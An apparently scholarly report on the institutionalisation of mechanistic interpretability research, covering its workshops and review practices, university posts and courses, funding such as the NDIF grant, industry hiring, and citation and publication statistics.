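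The community held its first workshop at a major conference on 27 July 2024, at ICML in Vienna. The organisers received more than 140 submissions. The website of the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) lists 93 accepted papers, at most about two thirds of those submitted.

The organisers complained that researchers in industry and academia worked in relatively separate circles, with slightly different notation and terminology. They put people from both groups on the programme. David Bau, by then at Northeastern University, gave the opening talk, and Olah spoke remotely. The panel included Saphra and Geiger from academia, Arthur Conmy from Google DeepMind and Stella Biderman from EleutherAI. Of the seven organisers, only Nanda listed a company as his main employer, although Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University was also a visiting researcher at Google.

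Authors could submit four or eight pages. The organisers wanted new techniques and studies of circuits, and also invited work that is harder to publish at a main conference, such as rigorous negative results, software, coding tutorials and clear explanations of existing ideas. They gave ARENA's teaching materials and Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper as examples. This let the community bring some of its forum habits into a conference.

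They also asked authors to address a common criticism, that the field relied on hand-picked toy tasks. One suggested topic was whether mechanistic methods could beat strong alternatives, such as fine-tuning, in a "fair fight" on a practical problem.

### A regional series in New England

Three weeks later, researchers around Boston held a smaller meeting at Northeastern. NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024) asked for abstracts of at most 500 words on unfinished or published work, and particularly encouraged graduate students at universities in the region. Bau and Max Tegmark of MIT were the senior organisers.

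For the second meeting, in August 2025, NEMI (2025) set a submission deadline of 9 August and promised answers on 12 August. The selection was light, since three days is long enough to pick out relevant abstracts and choose some for talks, but not to check results in detail. Participants got a two-hour poster session and help finding teammates, which may have mattered more to a student than a review.

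The series is useful evidence about whether the field had become established in universities, because it has continued without its founders' direct involvement. The third meeting, on 14 August 2026, moved to Boston University, with new student organisers and a senior committee that shared no members with the previous two (NEMI, 2026). Saphra was on the new committee. Jacob Andreas, who had joked about the newcomers reinventing probing, had served on the previous one. All the organisers named for 2025 and 2026 were at universities.

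### NeurIPS 2025 and the Actionable Interpretability workshops

The second large workshop took place at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, on 7 December 2025. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their abstract for the next workshop, that more than 600 people attended. Some were probably curious visitors from the main conference, so attendance overstates the number of active researchers.

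The 2025 workshop also had a wider scope. In 2024 the organisers had described the field as reverse-engineering the algorithms in neural networks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) welcomed any work that improved researchers' ability to understand networks through their internal states, according to its call for papers. This is close to the broad technical sense of "mechanistic interpretability".

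The NeurIPS workshop was several times larger than one of Price's invisible colleges, and its organisers set up a public directory to help people find one another. In *Sign up for the mech interp workshop directory!* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025), one organiser described the frustration of not knowing who was at such a big conference. Mullins expected this loss of community in a growing specialty.

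By then interpretability researchers had also started the Actionable Interpretability workshop, first held at ICML in July 2025. The organisers invited papers that used findings about models to solve practical problems, compared interpretability with simpler methods such as prompting, or argued that usefulness should not be a goal at all (Actionable Interpretability workshop, 2025). Wiegreffe and Geva were among the organisers of the second edition, scheduled for 9 October 2026 at COLM, a conference on language models, in San Francisco (Actionable Interpretability workshop, *Workshop on Actionable Interpretability@COLM 2026*, 2026).

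Even at this workshop, 21.8% of submissions were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer, Orgad, Barez and colleagues report in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. The figure does not measure how much interpretability research is useful, since authors chose to submit to a workshop on that theme and one reviewer's complaint was enough for a paper to count. Orgad and colleagues partly blame publication standards. In their view, a paper can be accepted for the novelty of its method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering.

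According to an attendee's account, *is interpretability for control or for science*, someone at the 2025 workshop asked the panel how to interest other fields when researchers there often considered interpretability not very useful. One panellist replied, half-jokingly, that there was no need to convince anyone to join.

### How selective was the 2026 workshop?

The third large workshop took place at ICML in Seoul in July 2026. Biderman reported about 800 submissions and slightly under 200 acceptances, but also a final acceptance rate below 20%. These figures do not quite agree, since 195 acceptances out of 800 submissions, for example, would be a rate of about 24%.

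The two figures may have covered different sets of papers. The organisers also welcomed papers that ICML had already accepted for its main conference. If 60 of the 195 accepted papers were of this kind, leaving them out of both totals would give 135 acceptances from 740 submissions, or 18%, and all of Biderman's figures would be right. But this is a guess, and rounding or late withdrawals could also explain the difference. The organisers wrote their call for papers and abstract before the decisions, so neither document shows which explanation is correct.

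On either reading, the workshop had become much harder to get into. Submissions had grown to more than five times the 2024 level, while acceptances had roughly doubled.

A workshop acceptance rate of 20% or 25% isn't directly comparable to a main conference's, even though ICML has accepted roughly a quarter of its main-conference submissions in recent years. A workshop lasts one day and has limited space for posters, so its rate falls when more people apply, even if the reviewers' standards stay the same. Submitting to a workshop is also easier. Authors can send four pages on an unfinished project, at a stage when many would not risk a main-conference submission, and they can send the same work to a conference as well.

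Workshops and main conferences can also share papers. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) invited papers under review at NeurIPS as well as those ICML had accepted. One strong paper could therefore count as a success for both kinds of venue. A fair comparison would need to follow the same papers through both kinds of review, or at least separate new four-page submissions from finished papers.

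### What does workshop review provide?

Most of these workshops are *non-archival*, meaning the organisers do not publish accepted papers in formal proceedings. Authors can therefore present a result, improve it in response to criticism, and then submit it to a conference or journal. BlackboxNLP accepts both archival and non-archival papers. The archival papers go into the permanent collection of the Association for Computational Linguistics, so their authors cannot publish them elsewhere.

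In 2024 the ICML workshop's organisers accepted papers that were under review elsewhere, but refused any that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. By 2026 they welcomed papers from ICML's own main conference. A workshop acceptance may therefore mean that a paper is promising early work, or that it has already passed a more demanding review. A count of the field's publications could also include such a paper twice.

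Review at the ICML workshops was double-blind, meaning reviewers and authors did not know each other's names. This matters in a field with famous company labs, because an independent researcher's paper on sparse autoencoders can compete with one from Google DeepMind without either paper listing an affiliation. A reviewer may still recognise a project from an earlier forum post or from its use of a company's private model. In 2024, independent researchers without an institutional email address could wait up to two weeks for an account on OpenReview, the website that handled submissions.

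Anonymous reviewers did not necessarily reproduce the experiments. In 2024 the ICML workshop's reviewers judged originality, technical strength and relevance, but the organisers did not expect them to read the appendices. This gap matters for interpretability because the appendices may contain the tests of a circuit on other prompts or models. The Actionable Interpretability workshop had no rebuttal phase, so authors could not correct a reviewer's misunderstanding before the decision. For papers that ICML had already accepted, that workshop's organisers checked only whether the topic was relevant.

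NeurIPS (2025) describes workshops in its guidance for organisers as informal venues for discussing work in progress, so none of this makes them a failure. Readers who treat every accepted workshop paper as an established result expect more of the review than the organisers promised.

### Workshops, conferences, journals and lab sites compared

A main conference gives authors more chance to reply to reviews than a workshop does, but it takes longer. According to AI Scholar's *ICML 2026*, main conference authors received reviews on 24 March, had until 30 March to respond, and learned the decision on 30 April. These last stages alone took 37 days, while the conference's mechanistic interpretability workshop took 35 days from its submission deadline to its decisions.

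A main conference also publishes papers in permanent proceedings and reaches an audience well beyond the specialty. But its reviewers cover a huge range of topics. ICML 2026 received 23,918 submissions, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026). An author may get reviewers who know how activation patching can mislead, or reviewers who have never used it.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a journal that does not follow the fixed conference calendar. Its reviewers mainly judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, so a paper need not look like a major advance. These criteria suit careful replications and long surveys, and Bereska and Gavves published their 2024 review of mechanistic interpretability there. Journal papers used to have no automatic place on a conference programme, but this has begun to change.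 NeurIPS (2026) selected 88 journal papers for presentation at its December conference, 64 of them from TMLR.

Lab websites remain important alongside these venues. Two groups were behind the sparse autoencoder work of 2023. Sharkey's took its paper to ICLR 2024, while Anthropic published on its own site. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Anthropic's report with inspiring a flurry of further research. A company with a large readership can evidently influence other researchers without a conference, though its reports might still have benefited from outside review.

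| Venue | Review | Permanence | Speed | Career value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-archival workshop | Usually anonymous; often brief | No formal proceedings; authors can publish elsewhere | About a month from deadline to decision | Good for feedback, contacts and a first credential |
| Main conference | Anonymous, with replies from authors | Formal proceedings | Several months, with fixed deadlines | Usually the most useful for academic jobs in machine learning |
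| TMLR | Anonymous, with replies and revisions | Permanent journal publication | Authors submit at any time; the wait varies | A recognised publication, though often less visible than a conference paper |
| Lab site | Colleagues and any outsiders the company invites | Depends on the company; authors can make corrections | As soon as the company approves | High at a famous lab, but outsiders cannot choose this route |

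The last column reflects common customs in academic hiring, which vary between departments. A student new to the field can also combine the routes by posting a draft online, presenting it at a workshop a few months later and submitting an improved version to a conference. It is a separate question whether peer review has made the field's causal claims more reliable.

### Does interpretability need its own conference?

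In June 2026, when the ICML workshop announced its decisions, researchers discussed whether interpretability should have its own conference. The most obvious reason to create one was to make room for more papers. The workshop had rejected around 600 papers, if Biderman's totals were right, and a conference of several days could have accepted more of them without lowering the standard. It could also have published formal proceedings and assigned every paper to specialist reviewers.

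A separate conference would also be more secure, because workshop organisers have to compete for a place each time. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, report that they received 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and had room for 44. They made the selection without outside reviewers. They were confident that about 70 proposals would have made great workshops, so they had to reject some of these for reasons other than quality. They also had to decide, case by case, whether an established group should run its workshop again or give way to new organisers.

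The NeurIPS organisers accepted 102 workshops for December 2026, none of them titled "Mechanistic Interpretability". They did accept narrower workshops, such as "Interpretability as a Science" in Sydney and "Interpretability for Discovery" in Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026). Interpretability researchers can therefore still meet at NeurIPS, but in workshops on different continents.

A new conference could, however, separate interpretability from the people who build and train models. At ICML or NeurIPS, an engineer can drop into an interpretability session between talks on other subjects, but few would travel to a specialist event. That would be a serious loss if Orgad and colleagues are right that the field already has too little influence on practice. Crane gave a similar warning about schools with their own journals.

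A new conference would not solve the shortage of reviewers either. The workshop's organisers appealed publicly for reviewers in both 2025 and 2026, and a conference that reviewed more papers in greater depth would need many more. *Distill* had closed to new submissions partly because its volunteers burned out. A new conference would also have to earn a reputation before publishing there helped anyone get a job, and many researchers would therefore keep sending their best work to ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. BlackboxNLP already offers archival publication to researchers who work on language.

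A separate conference would have a precedent in explainable AI, a neighbouring field that includes methods that don't use a model's internals. Ferreira (2025), in *CFP*, announced the fourth World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for 2026, covering law, psychology and philosophy as well as computer science. Its breadth makes it a poor fit for detailed work on circuits, but it shows that a conference on explanation can attract enough people to keep running.

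By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have announced a separate conference for mechanistic interpretability or for interpretability as a whole. Smaller meetings outside the big conferences may be enough for now, and academic institutes have begun to host them. IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, held a five-day event called *Foundations of Interpretability* starting on 31 August 2026. Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, has scheduled a seminar called *Mechanistic Interpretation of Generative AI Models* for October 2027. Its four organisers all work at universities, and participants will need an invitation, as they did at MIT in 2023.

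## How did the field gain university posts, courses and funding?

Conferences gave mechanistic interpretability researchers somewhere to present their work, but not the salaries and student supervision that universities provide. By 2026 several universities had professors, courses and doctoral students in the subject.

Mullins defined a specialty by its posts and training rather than its publications. Posts and training are better evidence that a field can last, because researchers who work on a topic only briefly can still publish many papers about it. Paper counts also rise whenever established researchers adopt the field's label, even if nobody new has joined. A professor who accepts a doctoral student commits to roughly five years of supervision, and the student will need examiners, colleagues and eventually a job. Where all of these exist, the work can continue after its founders lose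 interest.

### Who holds the posts?

David Bau, who led the Network Dissection work at MIT, was a software engineer for more than twenty years, eleven of them at Google, before starting a doctorate in 2015. Bau later spent a year in Martin Wattenberg's laboratory at Harvard, then took a post at Northeastern University in Boston. In *Assistant Professor at NEU Khoury*, Bau (2021) announced the job a year ahead and used the same message to recruit doctoral students who wanted to study the internal structure of neural networks.

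Bau's curriculum vitae now lists eleven doctoral students. One is Andy Arditi, who earlier led a paper with Neel Nanda on how language models refuse requests. Bau has also served on doctoral committees at other universities, including those of Fazl Barez at Edinburgh and Jack Merullo at Brown. Such committees are a sign that other universities will award doctorates for work in this young specialty and can find someone qualified to examine it.

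The table lists the posts of eight prominent researchers in the field. "By" before a year means the person already held the post that year but may have been appointed earlier.

| Researcher | University | Date | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas | Harvard | Wattenberg's laboratory by 2021 | Data visualisation at Google |
| David Bau | Northeastern | From 2022 | Neurons in image networks |
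| Yonatan Belinkov | Technion, Israel | By 2024 | Probing of translation and speech models |
| Mor Geva | Tel Aviv | By 2024 | How transformers build their predictions |
| Naomi Saphra | Harvard (Kempner Institute) | By 2024 | How language models change during training |
| Sarah Wiegreffe | Maryland | From August 2025 | Attention and explanation in language models |
| Aaron Mueller | Boston University | By 2026, after working with Bau | Causal analysis of language models |

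Bau, Mueller and Wiegreffe were known for interpreting models before they became professors, so their departments presumably wanted that research. Hiring them was a weaker commitment to the field than setting aside a permanent post for mechanistic interpretability. Belinkov finished a thesis on the internal representations of language networks in 2018, two years before Olah's group first used the label. Wattenberg and Viégas already had long careers. Other senior academics have come from more distant fields, such as Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT.

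None of the eight professors had worked on Olah's teams at OpenAI or Anthropic. Company researchers made the subject popular, but most of these professors came from academic research on vision and language. Eight well-known people are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show what proportion of the field's professors took that route.

### What do the courses teach?

University teaching on the subject began before most of these posts existed. In 2020, Bau, Belinkov and others ran a short course at MIT called "Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks". It covered saliency maps, fairness and explanations in ordinary language. Students worked through exercises in online notebooks, as ARENA's participants later did.

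Courses now use the newer name, mechanistic interpretability. Carcassi's course *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* offered six credits to master's students at the University of Amsterdam in 2025–26. After a week of lectures and presentations, the students worked in groups with tools such as sparse autoencoders and activation patching. Wiegreffe planned a graduate seminar on interpreting language models for the first term at Maryland.

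Bau's spring 2026 course aimed to get students to publish. It put each doctoral student from another discipline in a team with computer science students and a mentor from Bau's laboratory (Northeastern University, 2026). The team chose a concept from the outside discipline, looked for it inside a language model and tried to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. In successive weeks, students learned to locate facts by patching, train probes and trace circuits. The reading on probes included the control tasks that NLP researchers had introduced in 2019, so students learned the older criticism of probing along with the method. A second Northeastern course that term began with mechanistic methods and then turned to how to make them useful (Northeastern University, *Actionable Interpretability*, 2026).

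Stanford's first course called "Mechanistic Interpretability", also in spring 2026, received more than 200 applications. Stanford enlarged the class but still turned people away because it lacked staff, project mentors and computing power. Atticus Geiger, one of the four instructors, and the course manager both worked at Goodfire, a San Francisco startup that sells interpretability tools. Nanda, Bau, Saphra and Anthropic's Jack Lindsey gave guest lectures.

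Goodfire had already given three lectures in another Stanford course the previous autumn. The company explained in *Stanford Guest Lectures* that it wanted more people to understand research directions that had barely been described outside the background sections of papers. Few professors could have taught students this material, and the lectures also gave Goodfire an audience for its own approach.

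Some groups with a syllabus are informal. Fithian (2026), in *AI Interpretability*, set out fifteen weeks of material for a graduate reading group at Berkeley, advertised together with other events on AI risk. Such a group can introduce people to the field, but it may stop meeting when its organiser gets busy.

These examples come from a handful of universities, most of them rich and American, so they don't show how common such courses are. The subject still lacks a standard textbook. Anthropic told applicants for an interpretability job that "the first textbook is years away", and Lan and colleagues were still hoping in 2026 that community-written guidelines might grow into one.

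### What kinds of job name the field?

Universities have started to name mechanistic interpretability in job advertisements, mostly for temporary research staff. Stanford's *Interpretability Research Engineer (1 Year Fixed Term)* required a strong understanding of the field's techniques and literature. Stanford has also sought a scientist to lead mechanistic interpretability research on AI models of the brain. Augenstein's *Postdoc in Mechanistic Understanding of AI Reasoning at University of Copenhagen* advertised a position in an established NLP group, which suggests that the field's vocabulary has spread to laboratories already studying language models.

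Other advertised jobs involve interpretability more generally. An Oxford post listed by AcademicJobs lasted six months and paid at an annual rate of £35,681 to £41,636. MIT sought a technical associate with interpretability experience for a job funded until September 2027.

Companies and nonprofits use the name too. Radical Numerics, a startup that builds AI models for biology, advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). The nonprofit Principles of Intelligence recruited temporary staff to help its Ambitious Mech Interp division finish papers before a NeurIPS deadline.

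Under Mullins's definition, even a one-year post is some evidence of a specialty, since an institution has described a role and the knowledge it requires. But a researcher on a six-month contract can't promise to supervise a doctorate. None of these university advertisements was for a permanent professorship in mechanistic interpretability. Professors such as Bau hold posts in computer science, and their successors could work on something else.

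### Who pays?

Charities concerned about AI risk paid for much of the field's early growth outside companies. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace millions of dollars in grants to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Future of Life Institute, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers. They don't separate grants to universities from grants to nonprofits or people working alone, so their figure gives little indication of how much academic research the charities supported.

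They also warned in 2024 that some of this money could disappear if people worried about AI risk decided the research was not helping. A professor with a permanent post would keep the job, but might be unable to pay new doctoral students.

Public funding is easier to trace in the United States. In May 2024 the federal National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $9 million for Northeastern to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led by Bau. NSF said the project would give American researchers access to the internal computations of very large language models, which universities could not then provide.

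HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record, lists a four-year term starting 1 May 2024. NSF is committing the money in instalments, beginning with $1.6 million and reaching a total of $6.2 million by August 2025. The grant also covers teaching materials and workshops, planned with a network of 63 universities and colleges. NDIF is open to any research on a model's internals, so the $9 million supports mechanistic interpretability mainly in the broad technical sense.

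There is less evidence of public money elsewhere. Bau gave a talk called "European Deep Inference Fabric" at a workshop in Nuremberg in October 2025. This suggests that people were discussing a European counterpart, but it does not show that a government had paid for one.

### How does NDIF work?

A university researcher can download the weights of an open model but may have nowhere to run it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. The weights alone would fill more than ten of the 80-gigabyte processors that well-equipped laboratories use. The researcher would also have to write software that splits the model across these processors and make the experiment work with that software.

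NDIF keeps such models running on shared machines and lets researchers send their experiments to them. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe the procedure:

1. The researcher writes an experiment on a laptop with NNsight, a free software library. The code can look much like code for a small model.
2. NNsight does not run the experiment straight away. It records the steps as an *intervention graph*, a list of operations and the connections between them.
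3. The laptop sends this graph to NDIF, which inserts the operations into the large model's calculation at the right places.
4. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher asked to save.

The graph connects to the model through *getters*, which read values from the model's calculation, and *setters*, which write values back. For activation patching, a getter could read an activation from the Eiffel Tower run, and a setter could use it to replace the corresponding activation in the Colosseum run. The connections may not form a loop, so an experiment can't use a result to change an earlier step that the result depends on.

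In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is "The truth is the". The code sets three neurons in one layer of an eight-billion-parameter model to 10 at the last token, and the model's answer changes from "truth" to "lie". This takes three lines of code with NNsight, and the researcher can send the experiment to NDIF by adding one option to one of those lines.

Sharing saves money because many people can use one loaded copy of a model. On an ordinary university supercomputer, each researcher reserves processors and loads a separate copy, even for an experiment that takes seconds. Petals, an earlier system, shared the work among volunteers' computers but had to send activations back to the researcher whenever an experiment changed them. NDIF changes them on the servers that run the model. One activation vector from Llama 3.1 405B is about 33 kilobytes, so the results NDIF sends back can be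 tiny compared with the model's weights.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the system partly in response to their survey of 184 interpretability papers. After February 2023, 60.6% of the papers studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets about 25%, even though much better open models were available by then. Cost and engineering are plausible reasons, but a small model can also be the sensible choice for a detailed study, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

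By June 2026 the service offered Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. NDIF counted more than 110 published papers that had used the service or NNsight. Some may not have needed the shared machines, since NNsight also runs on a researcher's own computer. NDIF limits the publicly funded computing to people with an American affiliation or collaborator, but anyone may use the software.

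Academics can now use NDIF to patch activations in very large open models from a laptop. They cannot use it on models whose weights are private, such as Claude, and only Anthropic can decide who may patch Claude's activations.

### Who moves between universities and companies?

Bau's former postdoctoral researchers have taken jobs in both academia and industry. Mueller became a professor at Boston University, Sam Marks joined Anthropic, and Chris Wendler went to the startup World Labs. Merullo went to Goodfire after a doctorate at Brown and was later a guest lecturer at Stanford. One doctoral student announced on Twitter that they had paused their PhD to join Anthropic's mechanistic interpretability team full time.

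Some researchers moved in the other direction, including Wattenberg and Viégas, who went from Google to Harvard. Bau also went from Google to a university, but he had worked on search and messaging products at Google, so he arrived as an experienced engineer rather than an interpretability researcher.

Some researchers work in academia and industry at the same time. Geiger taught at Stanford while employed by Goodfire. Barez listed both Oxford and Martian, a startup, as affiliations on the 2026 paper by Lan and colleagues. Whether such people count as academic or industry researchers depends on which affiliation one reads first.

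Goodfire shows how quickly private money can create jobs. Less than a year after its founding, the company announced that it had raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). The two rounds total about 22 times the NDIF grant. This comparison somewhat overstates Goodfire's advantage, because investors expect products and a financial return, while NDIF's money pays for a service that researchers use for free. Goodfire says its team includes early members of the interpretability efforts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as "professors on leave".

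### Do companies drain the universities?

Companies plausibly slow the field's growth at universities by hiring away researchers. They can usually pay far more than a university pays a junior researcher, and they can offer access to models that no professor has. Each person who leaves could have taught a course or supervised students, and Stanford was already short of project mentors.

But the prospect of a company job also gives students a reason to learn the subject. Someone choosing a doctorate may be more willing to risk five years on a new field if several employers are hiring in it. Companies also recruit from outside interpretability. One member of Anthropic's team had switched from astronomy, so that hire took nobody from a university interpretability group. The 200 applications at Stanford are consistent with students wanting jobs in the field, though they may have applied out of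 curiosity or concern about AI risk instead.

Individual moves can't settle the question, because nobody knows what each person would have done without the company's offer. A better test would be to track where everyone who started a doctorate in the field was working several years later, and compare years when companies hired heavily with years when they didn't. Most of the relevant students started too recently for that.

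A field can also maintain its number of academic supervisors when most graduates leave for companies, so the share who leave is the wrong figure to watch. If a professor trains ten students over several years and nine join companies, the number of supervisors holds steady as long as the tenth becomes a professor who trains ten more, and it grows if two become professors. Most academic fields already work this way, since they train many more people than they can employ. With Mueller's appointment, Bau's group has already produced one new professor.

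The field has so few supervisors that losing a handful of established professors could do more harm than losing dozens of graduates to Anthropic. A professor who takes leave to join a startup may stop accepting students at once, and the department can't easily hire a replacement while the professor still formally holds the post.

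## What do citation and publication data show?

The number of conference papers on mechanistic interpretability rose almost eightfold between 2023 and 2025, far faster than AI research as a whole. It is much harder to show whose work those papers built on, because nobody appears to have published a citation study of the field, and the databases such a study would use omit many of its best-known works. The closest substitute is a large study of interpretability within NLP, which found that researchers in other parts of NLP often cite interpretability papers.

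### How fast has the literature grown?

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, assigned keywords to 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences (ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted for their main programmes between 2017 and 2025. Their figures for mechanistic interpretability start in 2023:

| Year | Mechanistic interpretability | All papers | Share |
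|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 0.51% |

Although the conferences grew by 63% over these two years, the field's share of all papers rose nearly fivefold, to only about one in 200.

Some of this growth probably came from the success of language models, which gave researchers something new to interpret. Papers with a language-model keyword rose about fourfold over the same period, from 944 to 3,720. If mechanistic interpretability had grown only at that rate, it would have had about 51 papers in 2025 instead of 100. This comparison is crude because the 2023 count for mechanistic interpretability is so small that a handful of extra papers would change the result noticeably.

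Some of the growth may also come from researchers using a fashionable label for work they would have done anyway. Khanbayov and Kurban took their keywords from titles and authors' own lists, so they would count this relabeling as growth. But relabeling can't explain all of the growth, because the broader keyword "interpretability" also reached 4.4 times its 2022 level by 2025, while the total number of papers only a little more than doubled.

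Mechanistic interpretability could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, according to one forecast. In a test on older data, the forecasters' method for spotting topics about to take off flagged 71 topics, of which only 19 went on to at least triple.

Other sources give very different totals. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 3 publications in Web of Science for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024, although the first ICML workshop alone accepted 93 papers in 2024. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a collection of about 13,000 papers and blog posts. The collection is not limited to one year and includes relevant works whether or not they use the term "mechanistic interpretability". It draws mainly on OpenAlex, a free catalogue that covers far more than Web of Science, and adds research blogs that academic databases do not index.

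The conference figures are the best measure of growth because they come from the same venues each year, but none of the figures in this section reliably measures the field's absolute size.

### Three ways to connect papers

Researchers build a *citation graph* to study how papers relate to one another, which paper counts don't measure. Papers are the graph's nodes, and citations are the links between them. Researchers can then connect papers in three ways.

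*Direct citation* is the simplest measure. If paper A lists paper B in its references, A's authors knew of B and chose to acknowledge it. Direct citations can therefore show whether one community acknowledges another, and whether the acknowledgement is mutual.

*Co-citation* connects two papers when a later paper cites both. Vig and colleagues' 2020 study of gender bias in GPT-2 and Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper on transformers came from separate communities. If many later papers cite both, researchers evidently treat the two as part of one literature. Co-citations can accumulate for years, so they are useful for tracking whether two literatures are merging but of little use for assessing a paper published last month.

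*Bibliographic coupling* connects two papers that cite the same earlier work. It can be measured as soon as the papers appear and, unlike co-citation, doesn't change afterwards. If this year's papers from Anthropic and from university NLP groups share many references, their authors are drawing on a common background, even if they never cite each other.

In symbols, let *A*ᵢⱼ be 1 if paper *i* cites paper *j* and 0 otherwise. Then

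co-citations of *j* and *k* = Σᵢ *A*ᵢⱼ*A*ᵢₖ

shared references of *i* and *k* = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*A*ₖⱼ

Long reference lists overlap more often by chance, so analysts usually adjust for length. A common method is to divide the number of shared references by the square root of the product of the two lists' lengths. If two papers have 40 and 90 references and share 12, their score is 12/√(40 × 90) = 0.2.

An algorithm can then sort the graph into clusters of closely linked papers. Lai, Vilella and colleagues (2026), in *pyBiblioNet*, contrast this with topic modelling, which groups papers by the words they use. *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks* (Cunningham and Greene, 2024) points out that two research areas can cover the same topic but rarely cite each other, so the two methods can disagree. This may well have happened in 2022, when NLP researchers and the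 newcomers were both writing about attention heads. If a citation graph showed two clusters for that year and one for 2026, that would be good evidence that a single specialty had formed.

### How many citations should one expect?

A large literature will attract more citations than a small one, so analysts compare the observed number with an expected number. Here is an invented example. A group's papers contain 100 references, and 20 of them go to another literature. That literature makes up 60% of everything the group could have cited, so its size predicts 60 references. The observed-to-expected ratio is

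20 / 60 = 0.33

The group cites the other literature a third as often as it would if it chose papers at random.

Researchers don't choose citations at random, so ratios below 1 are normal between fields. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports ratios for NLP, computer vision and general machine learning, using NeurIPS papers to represent the last. In 2022–2024, papers in each field cited their own field about twice as often as its size predicted. NeurIPS papers cited NLP at 0.38 of the expected rate and vision at 0.65, while vision papers cited NLP at 0.11. A ratio of 0.33 would therefore be unremarkable between two broad fields, but more surprising between two groups that both study the internals of language models.

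Saphra found a similar pattern at ICML 2020, where over three times as many papers referenced CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as referenced any ACL conference. The relative size of the two literatures can't explain the gap. Khanbayov and Kurban report that CVPR accepted 3,050 papers in the previous three years and ACL's main conference accepted 2,478, and the other ACL conferences would add many more to the NLP total. However, Saphra's count covers every subject at ICML, so it doesn't measure interpretability specifically.

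Even a very low ratio does not prove that a group is ignorant of other work or has reinvented it. In the invented example, suppose half of the other literature is about an older kind of network that the group doesn't study. Excluding those papers removes 30 of every 100, leaving 30 from the other literature and 40 from elsewhere. The expected number of references falls from 60 to 43, and the ratio rises to 0.47, although the group's citations haven't changed.

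Authors may also cite one survey in place of ten original papers, or leave out a paper they know well, as the causal scrubbing team said it had done. A group with a normal ratio can still repeat an old discovery if it cites the other literature on everything except that discovery. Establishing reinvention requires comparing the methods and results.

Cunningham and Greene use a better baseline. They predict how often two research areas should cite each other from the similarity of their papers' text and from the surrounding literature, then look for pairs that cite each other much less than predicted. In explainable AI, they found such gaps between related areas, as well as some applications that were largely cut off from the rest of the field.

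This approach solves much of the problem of irrelevant papers. It could still miss a gap between groups that use different words for the same idea, because their papers would look less similar than they are. Casper complained that "superposition" and "entanglement" were two such words.

### Who cites interpretability research in NLP?

The most thorough evidence comes from NLP. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) combined a citation graph with a survey to test the criticism that interpretability research has little effect on how people build language systems. Mor Geva, a senior researcher in the field, co-wrote the paper, so the team had some stake in the answer.

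One study built a citation graph of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. It started with papers published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, then used the search service Semantic Scholar to add every paper that these cited or that cited them.

The conferences sorted their papers into subject tracks, including one for "interpretability and analysis" starting in 2020. For the other papers in the graph, the team trained a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract. It assigned each paper to one of 11 tracks or "other", and scored 0.61 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. The score is low partly because many papers could fit more than one track.

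The team also tested the classifier specifically on interpretability. It recognised 82 of 105 interpretability papers suggested by survey respondents. In a second test, it correctly classified 488 of 556 other papers, 50 of which were about interpretability according to two of the authors. Mosbach and colleagues report that every paper it labelled as interpretability in this second test was labelled correctly, but that it found only 42% of the interpretability papers. Those figures imply 29 mistakes, but the classifier made 68. The figures would match if the team accidentally swapped the two measures, so that the classifier found all 50 interpretability papers but also mislabelled 68 others.

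The swap would matter because the team concluded that its classifier applied the interpretability label sparingly. If the classifier instead applied it too often, it would have counted some outsiders as interpretability researchers. The graph would then understate how much outsiders cite the work, and the study's main finding would be more secure.

Most citations to interpretability papers came from other areas. The team confirmed this without the classifier, using only ACL and EMNLP papers whose tracks were known. Of 2,283 citations to interpretability papers, 846 (37%) came from the interpretability track. That track contained only about 7% of the papers, so it supplied more than five times as many of the citations as its size would predict. Other tracks had a similar pattern.

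Research areas varied widely in how often they cited interpretability research. In papers on large language models, 11.2% of the references to ACL and EMNLP papers were to interpretability research, compared with 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis.

Interpretability papers from 2023 also had a modest citation advantage over machine translation papers. A randomly chosen interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from the same year. In such comparisons, only the tracks on ethics and large language models beat interpretability that year.

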